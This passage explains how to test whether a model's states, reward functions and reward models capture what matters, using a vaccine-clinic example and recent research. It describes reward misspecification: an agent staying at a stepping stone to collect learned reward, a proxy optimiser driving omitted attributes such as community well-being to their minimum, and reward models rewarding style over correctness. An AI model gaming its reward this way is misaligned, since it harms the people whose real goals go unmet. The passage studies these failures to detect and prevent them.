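Comparing pairs of states requires only someone's judgement about which state is better. With 20 two-valued features, 524,288 pairs differ only in a given feature, so people have to sample them and can miss a feature that matters only in some states. For example, if red labels mark the wrong vaccine, colour affects the value of usable crates but not of spoiled ones. Someone who compared labels only on spoiled crates would drop colour from the model. Location also goes undetected in this first step because it matters only for prediction.

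Measuring the spread requires sampling states from each cell and finding their utilities. The main danger is that the sample misses a rare state. If one crate in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none, and it takes a sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The third step requires looking inside the cells under each option, and the results can't include an option nobody has tried. If the clinic had never replaced a crate's contents, 40% of shelf crates would have been usable under every option it tried, and the location model would have passed the test.

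The fourth step needs repeated observations of what follows each action, including actions that staff rarely take. Small differences are easy to miss. A fridge that spoils 1% of crates a day looks the same as one that spoils none until someone sees a crate spoil, and it takes about 300 crate-days of observation to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Small differences are even harder to detect from records that show only the cells, because successive moves may not be independent.

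Ranking options is the most direct test, but it requires their true scores, from trials or from a detailed model that people already trust. Like the third step, it can miss problems with options outside the sample. Weighting errors by the loss they cause matters because a count treats them all alike. The location model's two reversals caused losses of 0.10 and 0.35, while choosing the lorry over the cold van halved the number of usable crates.

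### Choosing a partition from limited data

A model can also have too many cells. Every split leaves fewer observations in each cell, so the estimated probabilities become less reliable. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weigh this estimation error against approximation error, which comes from merging states that differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, someone who plans with a partition loses at most

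2 / (1 − γ)² × (A + E),

except with a small probability δ. The approximation error is A = r + γt / (2(1 − γ)), where r is the largest error in a reward and t is the largest total error in the probabilities of moving to the cells. The estimation error is

E = 1 / (1 − γ) × √( ln(2 × cells × actions / δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of observations for the cell and action with the fewest.

In the earlier example, staff can move the crate once a day and it spoils only on the shelf. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and N observations for each combination of location, condition and action, the three cells of the bisimulation give A = 0 and E = 16.6/√N. Using only "usable" and "spoiled" gives A = 2.25 and E = 11.3/√N. The bound A + E is lower for the coarser partition up to N = 5, and for the finer one from N = 6.

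Neither bound is informative at that point. At N = 6, the finer partition's bound is about 1,350, although no policy can be worth more than 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would take about 11 million observations of each combination. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing partitions than for predicting how well either will do.

In practice A is unknown, so Jiang and colleagues estimate the difference with a statistical test. They calculate values in the coarse model, then update them once using the finer cells' data. They choose the finer partition if some value changes by at least 2E, where E is calculated with δ/3 in place of δ. In the two-cell model, a usable crate is worth 3.08. After the update, waiting is worth 3.77 in the fridge and 2.38 on the shelf. Both differ from 3.08 by about 0.69, which is enough to choose the finer partition once N reaches about 2,750.

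That is much later than N = 6. The delay is consistent with a proof by Jiang and colleagues that the chosen partition's bound is worse than the better partition's by at most a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The test is slow to add distinctions, which helps when a distinction is irrelevant. If the finer partition also recorded label colour, the test would almost always reject the extra cells.

Their guarantee applies only when each candidate refines the one before and the candidates are tested from coarse to fine. The test can't choose between the condition model and the location model, because neither refines the other. Importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value from records made under other policies, avoids this restriction, but it can use only records whose actions all match the policy. If staff chose between two actions at random each day for ten days, on average only one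 record in 1,024 would match.

Later methods compare candidates in pairs, as in a tournament. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) does this for estimated value functions. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this tournament can select more than the size of a model, but that its error shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the amount of data. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the 2022 paper's more specialised method. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) is a more recent example of work on tournaments.

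### Distances between reward functions

Even when the states are detailed enough, the objective itself may be in doubt because a computer learned it from examples. Comparing the learned rewards with the true ones number by number doesn't work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by 1,000 greatly changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values is almost equal to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

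In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if three changes can turn one into the other. The simplest is multiplication by a positive number. Another, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Let Φ be 1 in the fridge and 0 on the shelf, with γ = 0.9. Moving a crate into the fridge adds 0.9 to the reward, keeping it there subtracts 0.1 a day, and taking it out subtracts 1. The discounted total of these amounts is −1 for any crate that starts in the fridge and 0 for any that starts on the shelf, whatever staff do, so they can't affect the ranking.

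The remaining change redistributes reward among the possible next states without altering the average. A usable crate left on the shelf is equally likely to survive or spoil, so a reward of 1 either way is equivalent to a reward of 2 if it survives and 0 if it spoils.

EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes the effect of shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. EPIC removes shaping by averaging over pairs of states drawn independently, including impossible moves such as a spoiled crate becoming usable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function may give meaningless numbers for moves unlike those in its training data,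 and proposes DARD, a distance that accounts for which moves can happen.

STARC distances remove the effects of all three changes. One way is to pick a policy and replace each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow the policy than to follow the policy throughout. With the best policy for the crate, the advantage is −4.05 for taking a usable crate out of the fridge, −2.03 for leaving one on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. Every reward function that ranks policies the same way gives these numbers or a positive multiple of them. The distance compares the advantages from two reward functions after rescaling each set to a standard size.

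Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, roughly the most someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward function. They show that EPIC gives neither bound for regret as they define it, although EPIC's inventors had proved an upper bound for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues say that STARC distances take little computation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) disputes this, because computing a policy's value can take nearly as much work as the training these distances are meant to avoid.

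A small error in a reward function can cause a large loss. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a large reward M at a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The learned reward function is correct except that it also gives M/20 for being at a stepping stone towards the goal. The agent therefore gets the highest average learned reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. The learned reward function still ranks the final goal far above the stepping stone, so a test that only compares pairs of states would miss that it ranks policies wrongly.

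Evidence is mixed on whether a learned reward function's distance from the true one predicts how well policies trained on it perform. EPIC's inventors found that it did, even in new environments. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship in a study of four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function and train a policy on it. The study measured EPIC distance on 1,024 moves made by a competent policy. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

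These findings are compatible, because a reward function can rank bad policies in the wrong order and still lead to a good one. A large distance is therefore weak evidence against a reward function that someone will use only once, for one task.

### Testing reward models with pairs of answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that imitates human preferences by scoring answers. Researchers have applied versions of the first step to reward models, using pairs that should score the same and pairs that should score differently.

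In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of a better and a worse answer from an existing benchmark and altered them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. These included paraphrasing, adding typing errors and putting quotation marks around the text. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some did worse than chance under some changes. In the original maths questions, correct answers always appeared in a box and wrong ones under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven models that score answers directly lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

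They then trained a reward model with a penalty for giving an answer and its paraphrase different scores. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the ordinary way:

| Type of question | Ordinary, original text | Ordinary, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
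| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

With the penalty, accuracy fell less in every category, including under changes unlike paraphrasing. But the penalty also reduced accuracy on the original text, and the ordinary model was more accurate on safety questions even after the changes. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 answers or to help train a language model, the answers produced using the penalty version won up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so human judges might give a different figure.

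A model can rank two answers in the same order even after the gap between their scores changes. *DynaCF* (2026) therefore measures both the ranking and the margin after editing only surface features of the preferred answer. If that answer leads by 2 points before an edit and by 0.5 afterwards, the ranking is the same but the margin has shrunk by 1.5 points. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests the effect of length alone, using answers rewritten to be shorter with the same content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a flattering opening to both answers in some pairs.

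A reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass any test made only of pairs of answers that should score the same. RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 1,330 prompts, tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, in concise, detailed and heavily formatted styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, so a model that rewards style over content will fail them. *RightDiff* (2026) says that people inserted the errors deliberately. That may make the test too easy, because *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models have more trouble with errors that language models make naturally.

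A model can learn a distinction that works throughout its training data but does worse than chance elsewhere. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trained reward models on data in which agreeing with the user correlated with being correct, then tested them on data where the correlation was weaker. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, compared with 49% for random scores. With a similar bias about concepts, it fell to 31%. These were small networks with an artificial bias, so the figures don't show how often large reward models fail this way.

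### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses a distinction internally, which test scores don't show. It involves running the network on two inputs, copying part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as a coarse causal model predicts.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as an example. In a simple algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, one variable records whether to carry a 1. It is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Copying the 0 into the first sum changes the answer from 91 to 81. If some part of a network plays the role of this variable, copying that part's value from the run on 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64 should also give 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after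 this copying.

The information is usually spread over many artificial neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the network's activity that behave like the variable when copied. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the match only for the tested pairs and doesn't establish an exact abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is.

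A more serious problem is that the search can create the match it is looking for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Some activity in each layer can produce each output.
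- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If every input leaves a unique trace, a flexible map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and select activity that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

Their experiments show that this can happen even when the network can't do the task. Language models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With flexible maps, untrained networks reached 100% interchange accuracy. With maps restricted to rotations, accuracy followed the networks' real abilities much more closely. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences, so testing on new inputs can expose some false matches.

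*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for using only linear maps, since it reports no known causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a nonlinear one. But *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also create false matches. For example, one direction in a network's activity might separate sentences about men from sentences about women, while an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that copying the "gender" of a subject changes the verb from "is" to "are", even though the network never uses gender this way in normal operation.

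The carry variable seems to be a real case of this. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone couldn't find it, but rotations with a linear adjustment to two dimensions could. Removing those two dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. If addition depended on them, accuracy should have dropped much further, although networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. A convincing result therefore needs a simple map, tests on new inputs and a removal test, as well as high interchange accuracy.

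### Distinctions that nobody recorded

No test can reveal a missing distinction if the data don't record it. Suppose a fifth of the clinic's crates are past their expiry date and worthless, but the records list only location, condition and label. We can't build a pair from these records that differs in expiry date, and every "usable" crate seems to be worth 1, so the combined model passes all five steps. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because a clinic with no expired crates could have the same records.

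Staff can detect some missing features from data they already have. If expired crates also spoiled faster, a crate's history would help predict its condition, and staff could notice that the model lacked a feature. They can't detect a feature this way if it affects only a crate's value. To find it, they have to collect new data, for example by opening a random sample of crates and checking details that the model omits, or by asking doctors which vaccinations failed.

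### Search and omitted attributes

The other limit is that a search can find options unlike any in the test. Suppose the clinic tests a model that records only whether a crate arrives. It uses five couriers, and for each one, 80% of the crates that arrive are usable. Because that share is the same for all five, the model ranks them correctly. The clinic then searches hundreds of couriers for the highest arrival rate. It finds one that leaves out the heavy cooler, so 99% of its crates arrive but all of them are spoiled.

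In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such searches. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a lowest possible level. A machine optimises a proxy, a substitute objective that increases with some of these attributes and leaves out at least one.

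If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level, because otherwise the machine could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to improve the proxy. This may be harmless if the lowest level is not very bad. The main theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, for every level of utility.) Under this assumption, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising any such proxy leaves utility below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

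Their example is a website that ranks content. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a utility of 16, and that nothing can fall below 0. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes reach 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the others are 0. A test done while utility was still rising would show the proxy and utility in agreement.

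The theorem applies only to omitted attributes that compete for resources with included ones, so it doesn't imply that ignoring label colour will hurt the clinic. It also describes what happens once optimisation is complete and doesn't show how soon the damage starts.

One remedy is to make the machine keep all omitted attributes at their current levels. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good. For the website, these are initially revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, extra resources do equal good everywhere, and the person should stop the machine.

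Regular updates to the proxy guarantee improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world little between updates. If it can waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Combining regular updates with a requirement that the machine hold all attributes outside the proxy constant can reach the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the resource limit. In this combination, each updated proxy contains the attributes where resources currently do the most and the least good.

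Someone still has to know the current state of the omitted attributes to choose the next proxy. For the clinic, this means repeating the third and fifth steps on whichever courier the search selects and opening some of its crates before signing a contract.
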